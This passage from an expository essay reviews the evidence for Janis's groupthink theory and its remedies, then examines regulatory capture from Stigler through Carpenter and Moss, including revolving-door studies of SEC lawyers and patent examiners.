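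Robert Kennedy's warning to Schlesinger fits Kramer's account at least as well as Janis's. Kennedy told him that the decision had been made and further argument was pointless. An adviser who falls silent for that reason is deferring to a president and may not have changed his mind. Schlesinger clearly hadn't, because he later wrote that he bitterly reproached himself for his silence.

### Comparing historical cases

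Janis mostly studied decisions that had turned out badly. Aldag and Fuller object that people who know a decision failed tend to infer that the process behind it was bad, so they will find symptoms of groupthink if they look for them. Studying only fiascos also can't show what causes them, because successful groups may have had the same features. Janis did include successes for comparison, but only two, the missile crisis and the Marshall Plan for rebuilding Europe.

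Research on the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart after its launch in 1986, illustrates the problem. James Esser and Joanne Lindoerfer coded 88 statements in the official accident report as evidence for or against some element of groupthink, and found twice as many for as against. But they acknowledged that the defects they found might fit any theory of poor decision-making, and they had no good decision to compare with the launch. The report also contained no evidence about the group's cohesiveness, the one condition Janis considered essential.

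In 1989, Clark McCauley reanalysed Janis's own case histories, comparing six cases of groupthink with two of good process. He treated the missile crisis as two decisions. He classed the quick agreement that the United States had to make a tough military response as groupthink, and the careful choice of a naval blockade as good process. Cohesion and external threat were present in all eight cases, so neither could explain why some groups had decided well. By Aldag and Fuller's count, McCauley's other six preconditions were present 21 times out of a possible 36 in the groupthink cases (58%) and five times out of 12 in the others (42%). Watergate, the Nixon White House's cover-up of a burglary, accounted for six of the 21. In the other five groupthink cases, the preconditions were present half the time.

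McCauley also asked whether the members had really been persuaded. In four of the six groupthink cases he thought they had, as Janis's theory requires. In the other two, the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam, he found signs of public agreement without private acceptance. Ordinary deference, which Janis had tried to distinguish from groupthink, may therefore explain much of what happened in the Bay of Pigs case, his most famous example.

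Philip Tetlock and colleagues made the most thorough comparison in 1992. According to Esser (1998), in *Alive and Well after 25 Years*, they studied the seven decisions that Janis had analysed and three more that he had named as likely examples of groupthink. They used a method called a Q-sort, in which readers ranked a fixed set of statements about the group's behaviour by how well each matched the account in a published history. Tetlock and colleagues then compared these rankings with those that perfect examples of groupthink, careful decision-making and other kinds of failure would produce.

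All seven of Janis's original classifications held up. Of the three other cases he thought might be groupthink, the British cabinet's appeasement of Nazi Germany fit the pattern, but President Ford's rescue of the crew of the ship Mayaguez and President Carter's attempt to rescue American hostages in Iran did not. These results are a success for the theory, and the two cases that did not fit show that the method could distinguish groupthink from a decision that merely went wrong.

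Tetlock and colleagues also estimated the strength of each link in the causal chain. Structural and procedural faults were strongly linked to the drive for agreement, that drive to the symptoms, and the symptoms to the defects. The links from cohesion and from a stressful situation were weak. Ten decisions are few for a statistical model with so many parts, and the historians whose books supplied the data already knew how each decision had turned out. Even so, the weak result for cohesion is important because Janis considered cohesion central, and this study otherwise supported his theory more than any other did.

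### Experiments on cohesion and leadership

Experiments avoid the problem of hindsight because a researcher can assign groups to conditions before they make a decision. In 1977 Matie Flowers gave teams of four students a case about a school with several crises, including money troubles, a possible strike and an ageing teacher who could no longer cope. Some teams were friends and others were strangers. She trained half the leaders to invite discussion and the other half to press for their own solution. Each member had some facts that the others lacked, so Flowers could see who shared information.

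In Flowers's experiment, teams with a directive leader proposed fewer solutions and used fewer of the facts. Friendship made no difference, with or without a directive leader. Flowers suggested that the theory might have to drop cohesion as a critical variable.

Carrie Leana ran a similar experiment in 1985 with a better test of cohesion, since her cohesive groups had worked together in class for 15 weeks. Each group had 20 minutes to decide which employees a struggling business should lay off. Groups with directive leaders again discussed fewer options, and they tended to accept the leader's proposal. But their members privately agreed with the decision less than members of other groups agreed with theirs, which suggests they went along without being persuaded. The cohesive groups shared more information than groups of strangers did, so on this measure cohesion reduced self-censorship.

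Leana's result is less damaging than it first appears, because Janis had written that members of close groups feel freer to speak. He expected cohesion to suppress the doubt itself. But he also listed self-censorship among the symptoms, and he never explained clearly how a group could have both less and more of it. This makes his theory hard to test, because it can accommodate either result.

In a 1994 meta-analysis of nine laboratory studies, Brian Mullen and colleagues found no overall relationship between cohesion and the quality of decisions. According to Esser, there was some sign in their data of a harmful effect in large groups held together by personal liking rather than commitment to the task.

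Turner, Pratkanis and colleagues (1992), in *Threat, Cohesion, and Group Effectiveness*, came closest to producing groupthink in a laboratory. They thought earlier experiments had failed because putting friends in a room doesn't make them see themselves as a group, and because reading about a crisis doesn't make people feel threatened. In their first experiment, 180 students worked in groups of three. To create cohesion, the researchers gave some groups names and badges and had the members list what they had in common, while other groups listed their differences. To create threat, the researchers set up a video camera and told a group that if it performed badly, they would show the tape in university classes and corporate training sessions.

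Each group had to advise a factory where an ageing worker named Joe kept holding up the assembly line. Two judges scored the advice from 1 to 7. Hiring more staff, when the instructions said that none were available, earned a 1. The obvious answer of moving Joe off the line earned a 3, and rotating all the workers every hour earned a 7. The average scores were:

| | Low threat | High threat |
|---|---|---|
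| **Low cohesion** | 2.32 | 3.87 |
| **High cohesion** | 3.40 | 2.39 |

Groups with only cohesion or only threat gave better advice, while groups with both did badly, averaging below the score for simply moving Joe. Janis's theory predicts this pattern for cohesive groups, although the difference between 3.40 and 2.39 was not statistically significant. Groups with neither cohesion nor threat did just as badly, perhaps because they had no reason to try.

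The badges may also not have worked, since students in the cohesive groups did not report feeling closer. A second experiment, with 72 students, used better questionnaires and found that the method did create some cohesion. A third, with 123 students, made every group cohesive. Threatened groups averaged 2.17 and unthreatened groups 3.66, and this time the difference was statistically significant.

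Another condition in the third experiment suggests why the threatened groups did badly. Turner and colleagues played background music to some of these groups and told them it would probably harm their performance. A sign facing the camera said that distracting music was playing. The music had made no difference in an earlier trial, but it gave these groups something to blame if they failed. They averaged 3.68, as good as the groups under no threat. Turner and colleagues concluded that groupthink is a group's effort to protect its good opinion of itself, which becomes unnecessary when failure would not reflect on the group.

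These are the best laboratory results for Janis's theory, but the groups that gave the worst advice did not report more symptoms of groupthink than the others. In the first experiment, members of cohesive groups were more comfortable raising objections, and threatened members were slightly less annoyed by dissent. Turner and colleagues point out that people may not notice or admit to their own groupthink. Even so, finding the expected bad decisions without the expected symptoms supports only part of Janis's explanation.

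The broadest test came in 2000, when Won-Woo Park had people play roles in a decision-making exercise and checked 23 of the theory's predictions. According to Aldag, the results supported two predictions and were statistically significant in the opposite direction for seven, which leaves 14 with no clear result. If Park used the conventional 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about one significant result in 23 tests, so it probably doesn't explain the seven reversals. Park described Janis's predictions as "only partially correct", but support for two of 23 seems weaker than that suggests.

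### Do the eight symptoms belong together?

Doctors call symptoms that tend to occur together a syndrome. Janis's rule that nearly all the symptoms should be present makes sense only if the symptoms of groupthink also tend to occur together.

Questionnaires designed to measure groupthink give little evidence that Janis's eight symptoms are distinct. Esser reports on the Groupthink Index, a commercial test with five questions for each symptom. Researchers use a statistic called alpha to measure how consistently people answer questions about the same thing. It is usually between 0 and 1, and 0.7 is a common minimum. In a study of 284 people, alpha was 0.70 for the whole test but ranged from 0.02 to 0.46 for the individual symptoms. When Esser analysed the same answers statistically, they fell into three clusters, not eight. Answers to a different questionnaire fell into four.

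The experiments by Turner and colleagues also give little evidence that the symptoms of groupthink occur together. On Janis's account, pressure on dissenters should help create an appearance of unanimity, so annoyance at dissent and perceived agreement should rise together. In the first experiment, however, groups that were more annoyed by dissent perceived less agreement among their members, with a correlation of −0.51. In the third, the correlation was only −0.11. Most of the other symptoms were only weakly related. The questionnaires may be unreliable, since they often ask people to judge what their colleagues privately believe. But until someone measures the symptoms reliably, nobody can show that they occur together.

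In 2005 Robert Baron proposed that the symptoms of groupthink are common in ordinary groups and don't require Janis's special conditions. In his account, people tend to conform when they identify with a group, know what it expects them to think and doubt their own judgement, whether or not they face a crisis. This would explain the weak results on cohesion and stress. It would also make the charge of groupthink less informative, because a critic who found self-censorship in one field would have to show that it was worse there than in fields that had got their answers right.

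### Stakes, and the reviewers' verdicts

Defenders of the theory can reply that students advising an imaginary factory are very different from a cabinet deciding on war. Turner and colleagues made a similar argument about earlier experiments, but the threat in their own, an embarrassing video, was still mild. Even Aldag and Fuller, who are among the theory's harshest critics and proposed a rival model, agree that student groups are a poor test. Real groups have rivalries and a shared history, and their members have to live with their decisions.

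Presidents and their advisers had as much at stake as anyone could, but studies of these historical cases by McCauley and by Tetlock and colleagues also found that neither cohesion nor a stressful situation predicted groupthink. The objection about stakes therefore can't justify keeping those two preconditions, though it leaves open how strong the rest of the chain is under real pressure.

Two reviews from 1998 interpreted this evidence differently. Turner and Pratkanis counted fewer than two dozen empirical studies in 25 years, and noted that hardly any experiments had produced the bad decisions supposed to be groupthink's hallmark. They distinguished three interpretations of the theory. Under the strict one, groupthink occurs only when all the preconditions are present, and under the additive one, it gets worse with each precondition. No published study supported either. They preferred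 the third, looser interpretation, in which each precondition has its own effects, depending on the situation.

Esser, who had run some of the experiments himself, thought it was too early to judge the theory. He argued that investigators should look for an overall pattern and not require every symptom, since a group with no enemy, for instance, has nobody to stereotype. That is reasonable, but it abandons Janis's rule, and almost any failed decision will meet a loose enough standard. Esser's summary of the evidence was close to the critics' on the main points. Cohesion was a poor predictor, while a leader who pushes a favourite option and a lack of orderly procedure were better predictors.

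Aldag and Fuller caution that a leader who promotes one option and discourages discussion of the others causes an incomplete survey of the alternatives almost by definition. The experiments confirm that leaders can do this, but they show little about the psychology of groups.

Aldag wrote in 2022 that the shortage of direct tests of groupthink had, if anything, become more apparent, even as people applied the word to Brexit, terrorist recruitment and juvenile gangs. Dominic Cummings, once the British prime minister's chief adviser, used the word 15 times in his evidence to Parliament on the government's response to Covid. Aldag suspects that the theory's fame discourages research, because supporting results seem obvious and people disbelieve contrary ones.

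Some of what Janis described is real, and researchers knew about it before him. In the 1950s Solomon Asch asked people to compare the lengths of lines after everyone else in the room had given the same wrong answer, and many of them gave that answer too. In 1932 Richard Schanck had described what psychologists call pluralistic ignorance, in which each person who disagrees with the group thinks he is the only one and so says nothing. Ruth's two silent colleagues could be an example, if each took the other's silence for agreement. This could happen even if they were not close friends or under stress, and their team could publish a mistaken report without showing Janis's other symptoms.

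To show self-censorship, a critic should therefore look for doubts that people in the group held at the time but did not voice. Self-censorship may be serious enough on its own. Calling it groupthink in Janis's sense would require much more evidence and would rely on a causal theory that has mostly failed its tests.

### Remedies, and the trouble with devil's advocates

Janis recommended nine precautions. Leaders should ask every member to act as a critic and should keep their preferences to themselves at first. Organisations should set up separate groups to work on the same question, and a group should sometimes split in two and compare conclusions. Members should consult trusted colleagues outside the group, invite outside experts to challenge the group's views, study warning signals from rivals and hold a "second-chance" meeting to air remaining doubts before the final choice. At least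 one member should play devil's advocate whenever the group weighs its options. Janis admitted that the precautions could cause delays in an emergency, hurt feelings and increase the risk of leaks.

Janis's advice that leaders should avoid steering the discussion may be good even if his theory is wrong. The evidence for it is fairly consistent, since groups with less directive leaders brought up more facts and options in several experiments. It is less clear whether those groups made better decisions, because Flowers did not measure decision quality and other studies found no difference.

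Some evidence also suggests that orderly procedure helps prevent groupthink. Christopher Neck and Gregory Moorhead studied the jury in the 1984 trial of the carmaker John DeLorean on drug charges. They found most of the preconditions for groupthink but none of the symptoms, and they credited the jurors' methodical way of working. One case can't prove that, but an experiment by Tatsuya Kameda and Shinkichi Sugimori also suggests that a group's rules matter. Groups that had to decide unanimously made worse decisions than groups that could decide by majority.

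Holding people accountable for a decision may also help. Marceline Kroon and colleagues asked students to play prison administrators dealing with a riot, and told some groups they would have to account for their decisions. According to Esser, those groups found it harder to agree, shared influence more evenly and made better, less risky decisions, especially when members were individually accountable. In a later study, several of the effects appeared only in groups of men.

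Accountability might also backfire by making failure more embarrassing. Turner and colleagues found that cohesive groups did worse when failure would embarrass them. They suspected that outside experts, second-chance meetings and devil's advocates could have the same effect if members saw them as an attack on the group. Their remedy, an excuse prepared in advance, would be awkward for an evaluator that wants the public to trust its reports. It might be more practical for the team to publish how uncertain its methods are, so that a wrong answer would not disgrace the people who used them.

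Listeners can also dismiss a devil's advocate more easily than a sincere dissenter, because they know the advocate was told to make the argument. Charlan Nemeth and colleagues tested this in 2001 by comparing a person who sincerely held a minority view with several kinds of assigned devil's advocate. People who faced the sincere dissenter came up with more and better solutions than those who faced any of the advocates, including one who already held the assigned view.

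Johnson's White House shows how a group can neutralise even a real dissenter this way. The historian James Thomson, who worked there, said the inner circle made doubters feel at home as long as they kept their doubts from outsiders and did not challenge the group's basic assumptions. Once Moyers had become "Mr. Stop-the-Bombing", his colleagues knew what he would say and could feel broad-minded for letting him say it.

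Ruth's team would therefore do better to find out who has doubts than to assign someone to invent them. If the team's leader had collected written judgements before the meeting, the two worried colleagues would have learned of each other's doubts, and either could have argued against the report because she believed it was wrong.

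## What counts as regulatory capture, and how can it be proved?

Regulatory capture, unlike groupthink, always benefits someone outside the group, usually the industry that the regulator oversees. The best-known explanation of how this happens is *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), by the economist George Stigler. Stigler argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for the industry's benefit. Most economists had previously assumed that governments regulate to protect the public, for example by stopping a monopoly from overcharging.

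### What an industry can get from the state

Stigler listed four ways an industry could profit from the state's power to force people to do things, a power that companies lack.

| What the state can provide | Stigler's example |
|---|---|
| Money | US airlines received $1.5 billion in "air mail" subsidies up to 1968, even if they carried no mail |
| Control over new rivals | The Civil Aeronautics Board had not let a single new trunk airline start since its creation in 1938 |
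| Limits on substitutes, and help for products that people use alongside the industry's own | Butter producers want the state to suppress margarine and encourage bread |
| Price-fixing | A ban on paying interest on current accounts kept banks from competing for most private depositors |

Stigler thought that an industry with enough influence to get cash from the government would usually ask for something else, because new firms would enter the industry to claim a share of the cash. His main example was the American quota on oil imports, which its defenders justified as a way to secure supplies in wartime. By Stigler's figures, the quota cost consumers at least $5 billion a year, while $2.5 billion in cash would have been equally attractive to the industry, but existing refiners would have had to share the cash with every newcomer. He proposed as a general rule that any industry with enough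 political power will try to control entry.

Stigler didn't think an industry could get everything it wanted from regulation. Small firms have more influence in politics than in the market, so the smallest oil refiners received the largest import quotas for their size. Official procedures cause expensive delays. Outsiders also get a say in the industry's decisions, as when a railway tries to close a line that loses money.

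### Why the few outorganise the many

There were about 200 million Americans at the time, so the oil quota cost each of them roughly $25 a year. Stigler compared politics with shopping to explain why voters didn't get rid of it.

Shoppers decide on one purchase at a time, and people who don't want the product don't have to take part. A political decision binds everybody, so everybody is entitled to a say. Because a separate vote on each policy would be far too expensive, voters elect representatives to decide hundreds of questions for them. Few voters will study oil quotas to save $25, especially when one vote is unlikely to change anything.

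The refiners have much more at stake and are easier to organise. Any campaign for a favourable law has a free-rider problem, since a firm that contributes nothing still benefits if the law passes. Stigler conjectured that industries with a few dominant firms can raise more for such campaigns. Consumers have a much worse free-rider problem because they are numerous and scattered, and each has little to gain.

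Stigler then considered a politician who denies ten large industries their special favours. All ten will work to elect someone more agreeable, while the voters who gained from the refusals will hardly notice. Stigler thought nobody could stay in office on the combined support of people who opposed oil quotas, farm subsidies, airport subsidies and unnecessary naval shipyards.

An industry gives a political party votes and resources in return for regulation. The resources include campaign contributions, executives who run fund-raising committees, and jobs for party workers. Stigler suggested that so many politicians were lawyers because a company could hire a congressman's law firm but would have to bribe one who was a doctor. Competition between parties limits what a party can demand, because voters can replace one that demands too much.

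On this view, scolding regulators is pointless. Economists often complained that the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC), which regulated American railways, favoured them. Stigler thought this was like criticising a grocery chain for selling groceries. Reformers who wanted a different commission would have to change its political support and reward the commissioners for something other than serving the railways.

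Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, point out that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in his 1971 article, although almost every serious discussion of capture since then has cited it. Political scientists and historians had described industries manipulating their regulators well before 1971. Stigler contributed an economic explanation of why the industries would succeed.

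### Stigler's two tests

By the early 1930s every American state limited the size and weight of trucks. Stigler tried to predict each state's weight limits from the number of trucks per 1,000 people in farming, the average distance that railways carried freight, and the percentage of highways with a good surface. He expected farmers to push for heavy trucks to be allowed. He expected railways to oppose them most where rail journeys were short, because trucks competed best over short distances. He expected the public to worry less about damage where the roads were good. All three variables were statistically significant in the direction he predicted.

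The result for railways could also be explained without capture. Carrigan and Coglianese, drawing on the political scientist Daniel Carpenter, suggest that states with longer rail journeys may have been less densely populated. Heavy trucks would have endangered fewer people there, so a government that cared only about safety might also have allowed them.

A detail that Stigler mentions in passing is better evidence of capture than his statistics. Texas and Louisiana set a 7,000-pound load limit for trucks that served two or more railway stations, and so competed with the railway, but a 14,000-pound limit for trucks that served only one. It is hard to think of a safety reason for the difference, since the number of stations a truck serves doesn't change how much it damages the road.

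His second test concerned state licensing of occupations such as barbering, dentistry and embalming, which keeps out potential competitors. For each occupation, he tried to predict the year a state began licensing it from the occupation's share of the state's workforce and the proportion of its members who worked in large cities, where they would be easier to organise. Nine coefficients were statistically significant, all in the expected direction, but more than half were not significant, and these often had the wrong sign. When Stigler pooled the occupations, those with a larger share of members in large cities got licensing earlier (t = −4.00, where a value beyond about 2 in either direction is usually considered significant). The size of the occupation made no clear difference (t = −0.59).

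As with the trucks, there is a public-interest explanation. Carrigan and Coglianese note that states may have introduced licences first where customers most needed protection from incompetent practitioners, which could well have been in cities. The result for vets is harder to explain this way. States with more livestock relative to their rural population licensed vets later, although they presumably needed good ones most. Stigler had predicted this, because livestock farmers were organised customers who would have had to pay the higher fees.

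Cary Coglianese, in The Regulatory Review's *Assessing Stigler's Economic Theory of Regulation*, calls Stigler's empirical work "crude" and objects that Stigler did not check whether his results held up under different assumptions. Stigler knew his data were poor. For example, he had to use the number of barbers in 1930, although 14 states were already licensing them by 1910. He claimed only "a modicum" of support from his comparison of licensed and unlicensed occupations.

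One of Stigler's earlier results had a worse problem, an error in coding the data. In 1962 he and Claire Friedland compared electricity prices in American states with and without regulation and found a difference of less than 5%, which helped persuade economists that regulators might be achieving very little. Sam Peltzman, a Chicago economist, reran the analysis for an essay that later appeared in Chicago Booth Review (1993) and discovered that the error had hidden most of the effect. In the corrected estimate, regulation had cut prices by about a quarter and raised output by more than half. That estimate was still statistically weak, and later research has superseded it, but it suggests that the regulators were doing roughly what the public expected of them.

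### Peltzman's amendment, and rules that industry fought

Peltzman revised Stigler's theory in 1976 by giving consumers some influence over the regulator. Suppose a regulator sets air fares. Higher fares win support from airlines but lose support from passengers. A regulator who served only the industry would raise fares as high as the airlines wanted. Peltzman's regulator stops when a further increase would lose more support from passengers than it would gain from airlines. The industry gets part of what it wants, and how much depends on how strongly each side can reward or punish the regulator. Gary Becker developed the idea further in 1983, and according to Peltzman, Stigler eventually accepted both revisions.

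The revised theory is more believable but predicts less. After oil prices rose in the 1970s, American price controls moved money from oil producers to refiners, though both were organised industries with a great deal at stake. Peltzman admits that Stigler's theory does not clearly explain why the refiners won.

Events soon also counted against the original theory. In the late 1970s and early 1980s, the United States removed many of its controls on airlines, trucking, natural gas and telecommunications, including barriers to entry that, according to the theory, established firms should have been able to defend. It had also introduced extensive new rules on health, safety and the environment. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) points out that much of the regulation Stigler saw in the 1960s dealt with prices and entry, where capture seems more likely. A factory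 gains much less from an agency that limits its smoke than an airline gains from one that can stop its competitors from flying.

Companies often fought the new rules even when they stood to gain from them. The American drug laws of 1938 and 1962 made it more expensive to enter the industry, yet the established companies that would benefit most opposed both "tooth and nail" (Carpenter, ProMarket, 2021). Large polluters likewise spent heavily to oppose environmental rules that burdened their smaller rivals more. A defender of Stigler could reply that an industry that loses the fight over a law may still capture the agency that enforces it. That is possible, but it is a separate claim that needs its own evidence.

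Carpenter also objects to how Stigler inferred motives. In 1975 Stigler wrote that "the truly intended effects should be deduced from the actual effects" of a policy. Carpenter published a mathematical model in 2004 to show why this is a mistake. In the model, a drug regulator wants only to approve good drugs and reject bad ones. The regulator knows more about companies that have submitted many drugs before, so it is less uncertain about their next one and tends to treat them better than newcomers, even though nobody intended to give them an advantage. In later work, Carpenter and colleagues found that this model fitted the behaviour of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) much better than Stigler's theory did.

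### A definition, and two ways to divide it

After the financial crisis of 2007–2009, commentators on the left and right blamed captured regulators, usually without much evidence. Carpenter and Moss (2014) tried to give the charge a definite meaning. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* defines it as a process or result in which regulation moves consistently or repeatedly away from the public interest and towards the regulated industry's interests, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". The regulation may change in law or only in how officials apply it. Carpenter and Moss accept that other interests, such as trade unions, could also capture a regulator.

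The definition rules out several things that people often call capture. A single favour to a company doesn't count, because the shift must be consistent or repeated. An honest mistake by a regulator doesn't count either, even if it makes the industry rich. It also isn't capture when an industry persuades a regulator to drop a harmful rule, because the change serves the public.

Carpenter and Moss distinguish strong from weak capture by the harm to the public. Suppose a safety rule would bring the public net benefits of $100 million a year, and the industry gets the regulator to change it. If the net benefits fall to $60 million, the capture is weak, because the public is still better off with the rule than without it. If the altered rule costs the public $20 million a year more than it brings in benefits, the capture is strong, and the public would do better to abolish the rule or replace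 it entirely. Carpenter and Moss suspect that weak capture is fairly common. Contributors to their book examined agencies from the FDA to the Department of Transportation and found that capture was far from complete in each case.

The terms "weak capture" and "strong capture" can be misleading. A rule that the industry wrote entirely for its own benefit would still count as weak capture if the public gained from it overall. But in another essay for ProMarket, Carpenter describes strong capture as the industry effectively making and carrying out the policy, which concerns control rather than harm. A critic who alleges strong capture should therefore say whether they mean industry control or overall harm to the public.

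Carpenter and Moss also separate capture that keeps rivals out from capture that weakens rules. Stigler wrote about the first kind, in which an industry wants more regulation because it holds back competitors. In the second kind, which Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture, an industry gets an agency to write, apply or enforce rules less strictly than the law intended or the public interest requires. One possible method is to move a decision to a more lenient regulator. In the 1990s and early 2000s, for example, two federal banking agencies ruled that state mortgage laws did not apply to the banks they supervised. Carpenter and Moss think most of the recent alarm about capture has concerned corrosive capture.

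The right remedy depends on the kind of capture. If an agency's main effect is to protect established airlines, abolishing it may help passengers. If banks have persuaded an agency to stop enforcing its rules, abolishing it would free them from even more regulation. Deregulation, which Stigler's followers often recommended as the cure for capture, would usually make corrosive capture worse.

### The standard of proof

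Carpenter and Moss require a critic who alleges capture to establish three points:

1. The critic must state what the public interest is, definitely enough that others could show the statement to be wrong.
2. The critic must show that policy shifted away from that interest and towards the industry's.
3. The critic must show that the industry acted with the intention of causing the shift, and did so effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

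The first requirement is awkward because people disagree about what the public interest is. Some would define it by what democratic majorities repeatedly choose, and others by a calculation of costs and benefits. In his essay on measuring capture, Carpenter suggests using the laws that Congress has passed, so that capture would mean a departure from what a law intended. That benchmark is convenient for judging an agency, but it misses cases where an industry wrote the law itself. Legislatures created most of the truck limits and occupational licences that Stigler studied, so an agency that enforced them faithfully would not count as captured.

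The second and third requirements rule out the common argument that an industry must have captured its regulator because it is content with the rules. The economist Kip Viscusi noted in 1992 that large textile firms, having complied with the American limit on cotton dust in mills, no longer asked the government to change it. He presumed that they liked the way its cost kept out new competitors. Carpenter and Moss reply that rules are hard to change in the American system, and that inertia or public support could also explain the silence. The firms may also have had little reason to campaign for repeal because it wouldn't recover the money they had already spent on ventilation. They would be equally quiet whether they had captured the regulator or had lost the argument and complied, and workers would breathe cleaner air in both cases.

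Evidence about who benefits has the same weakness. The economist Roger Noll observed that all regulation redistributes income, so a researcher who looks for winners and organisations that represent them will almost certainly find some. In *Detecting and Measuring Capture* (2014), Carpenter concludes that the field's standards of evidence have been "rather low". Several generations of researchers have shown that decisions match an industry's wishes, but few have ruled out other explanations, such as the industry and the public wanting the same thing.

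Even a document that looks like a confession of capture may not prove it. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railway president not to seek the abolition of the ICC. He wrote that the commission satisfied the public demand for supervision, that this supervision was almost entirely nominal, and that the commission would come to share the railways' views as it got older. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since. Carpenter and Moss point out that it records a prediction by one man with a stake in the outcome, and doesn't show that the commission went on to do what he expected.

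The third requirement is the hardest to meet. Carpenter and Moss think the Civil Aeronautics Board comes closest to a proven American case. Stigler had noted its refusal to admit new airlines, and in 1975 a Justice Department official told the Senate that regulators generally used their discretion in favour of the people they regulated. But even in this case, Carpenter and Moss call the proof that the airlines' own actions produced the policy "elusive".

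This standard may miss some real cases of capture, since a company that pressures a regulator will try not to leave evidence. Carpenter and Moss acknowledge this risk, but they think false accusations are currently the more common mistake. Their standard seems right for someone who claims that capture has happened. It would be too strict for deciding whether to take precautions, because those are needed before capture happens.

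Carpenter and Moss apply the same three requirements whether the industry offers a regulator rewards, threatens political or legal retaliation, or influences the regulator's outlook without any material reward. The next section covers this last method. Researchers have had the most success measuring the effect of one reward, a future job.

### Do officials go easy on future employers?

The prospect of a job in industry could make a regulator more lenient or more strict. If companies hire former officials for their contacts and goodwill, an official who wants such a job has a reason to be lenient. But strict enforcement canImprove an official's chances if companies want people who understand the rules and are formidable opponents.

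deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2015), in *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?*, tested these two possibilities on lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets. They traced the careers of 336 lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases of misleading accounting between 1990 and 2007. By the end of the study, 58% were still at the SEC and 31% had left for private law firms. The researchers measured toughness by the damages the SEC collected, whether the lawyer referred the case for criminal prosecution, and whether the lawyer charged the chief executive personally.

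In cases that involved damages, the lawyers who left for law firms had won more than the others, and they were no softer on the other two measures. The difference was clearest among those who joined firms that often defended clients against the SEC, where any favours should have been most valuable. Lawyers whose new firm was at the 75th percentile for this kind of work had won 28% more in damages than those whose firm was in the middle of the range. They were also 6.8% more likely to have had cases that involved a criminal prosecution and 7.4% more likely to have charged the chief executive. But on a few measures, enforcement was weaker when lawyers who later joined such firms worked in Washington, close to senior officials, or went to firms with many former SEC staff.

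deHaan and colleagues could study only what happened after the SEC filed a case, because it doesn't release data on people it investigated but didn't charge. A lawyer who wanted to please a future employer might do so most safely by never bringing the case, and the study would miss this. They checked for it indirectly by looking at cases with heavy media attention, in which lawyers would have found it harder to avoid filing charges. They found no sign that lawyers compensated with softer treatment after filing. Four years after the study, *Revolving Elites* (Cox and Thomas, 2019) still described research on whether departing staff had weakened the SEC as inconclusive.

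The clearest evidence of favouritism comes from research on patents. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, studied just over a million applications to the US Patent and Trademark Office from 2001 to 2015. Examiners decide whether to grant each patent, and many later join the law firms that file applications for inventors. Within each specialised unit, the office assigns applications to examiners roughly at random, so an examiner can't simply choose the strong applications from a favoured firm.

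Patent examiners who later moved to law firms had a grant rate 8.5 to 11.9 percentage points higher for the firm that eventually hired them than for other firms. This is a large difference, given that the average grant rate was 63%. The lower figure comes from comparing the same examiner's decisions on different firms and adjusting for each firm's usual success rate, so the result can't be due to some examiners being generous to everyone or some firms writing better applications.

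An examiner might still favour a firm for an innocent reason, such as a high opinion of its work, and then apply for a job there. Tabakovic and Wollmann tested this explanation with further comparisons. Examiners also granted about 5 percentage points more patents to other firms in the same postal district as their future employer, although those firms never hired them. The favouritism was greatest in years when firms were hiring many examiners. Examiners who later left were also more generous to firms near their old university, where they tended to look for work, while examiners who stayed at the office were not. These patterns are hard to explain unless examiners were thinking about jobs.

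The extra patents also seem to have been worse. Patents that examiners granted to their future employers received 21% to 27% fewer citations from later patents, a common but rough measure of an invention's importance. The working paper had not been peer reviewed when Tabakovic and Wollmann revised it in 2024, but its evidence is unusually detailed.

Tabakovic and Wollmann cite a 2014 study of bank regulators by David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi as part of earlier research that compared states or periods and tended not to find capture. Such comparisons can show whether regulators become more lenient overall when more of them leave for industry, but they are less suited to showing whether a particular examiner was lenient with a particular bank.

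This difference may explain much of the apparent conflict between the studies. deHaan and colleagues asked whether SEC lawyers who left were lenient in general, while Tabakovic and Wollmann asked whether patent examiners favoured the firms they might join. An official could be strict with most people and still make an exception for a future employer. Two studies of credit-rating analysts suggest that bias and skill can go together. Analysts rated companies they later joined slightly higher, by about a tenth of a standard deviation, but in one of the studies, those who left for such jobs were more accurate overall. The type of work may also matter. An SEC lawyer can build a reputation by winning a well-known case, whereas hardly anyone except the applicant notices when an examiner approves a patent.

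Even the patent study doesn't fully meet Carpenter and Moss's standard. Its benchmark, that examiners should judge all firms' applications alike, is reasonable, and the study shows that examiners repeatedly departed from it. But it contains no evidence that the law firms set out to cause this. Tabakovic and Wollmann say that their results don't imply explicit agreements, and that unspoken understandings or social norms would produce the same pattern. An examiner could be generous in the hope of a job while the firm simply hired the best candidate. The public would get the same bad patents either way, so the patent office has a problem to fix whether or not it counts as capture.

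### Remedies and their costs

The usual response to the revolving door is a cooling-off period, during which former officials may not work for the companies they regulated or deal with their old agency on those companies' behalf. These rules vary in strength. When Robert Khuzami, the SEC's former head of enforcement, joined the law firm Kirkland & Ellis, he could not represent its clients before the SEC for a year. But *Former SEC Enforcer Joins Major Law Firm*, by the watchdog group Project on Government Oversight (POGO), pointed out that he could still advise his new colleagues behind the scenes. Khuzami defended the revolving door by citing a study of SEC lawyers' careers, apparently an early version of the one by deHaan and colleagues. POGO answered that such statistics might miss the revolving door's subtler effects.

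The patent results suggest that banning examiners from joining firms whose applications they had judged would miss much of the problem, because they would still have a reason to please other firms. A ban on joining any patent firm would remove that reason, but it would also keep examiners out of the best-paid jobs that use their skills. Ruth's employer would face the same choice, since she might want to work at most of the laboratories whose models she might test.

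Tabakovic and Wollmann warn that bans could discourage talented people from joining the office, and that the prospect of a private job may make examiners work harder. Their data could not show whether these drawbacks outweigh the benefits. If the SEC results are right, a ban could also weaken enforcement, because lawyers would have less reason to show their skill.

An agency could instead pay enough to keep its staff. After two years, patent examiners earn roughly $75,000 to $104,000, while a newly qualified patent attorney can earn up to $160,000. The patent office has about 8,400 examiners, so raising each salary by $50,000 would cost about $420 million a year, including raises for many people who had no intention of leaving.

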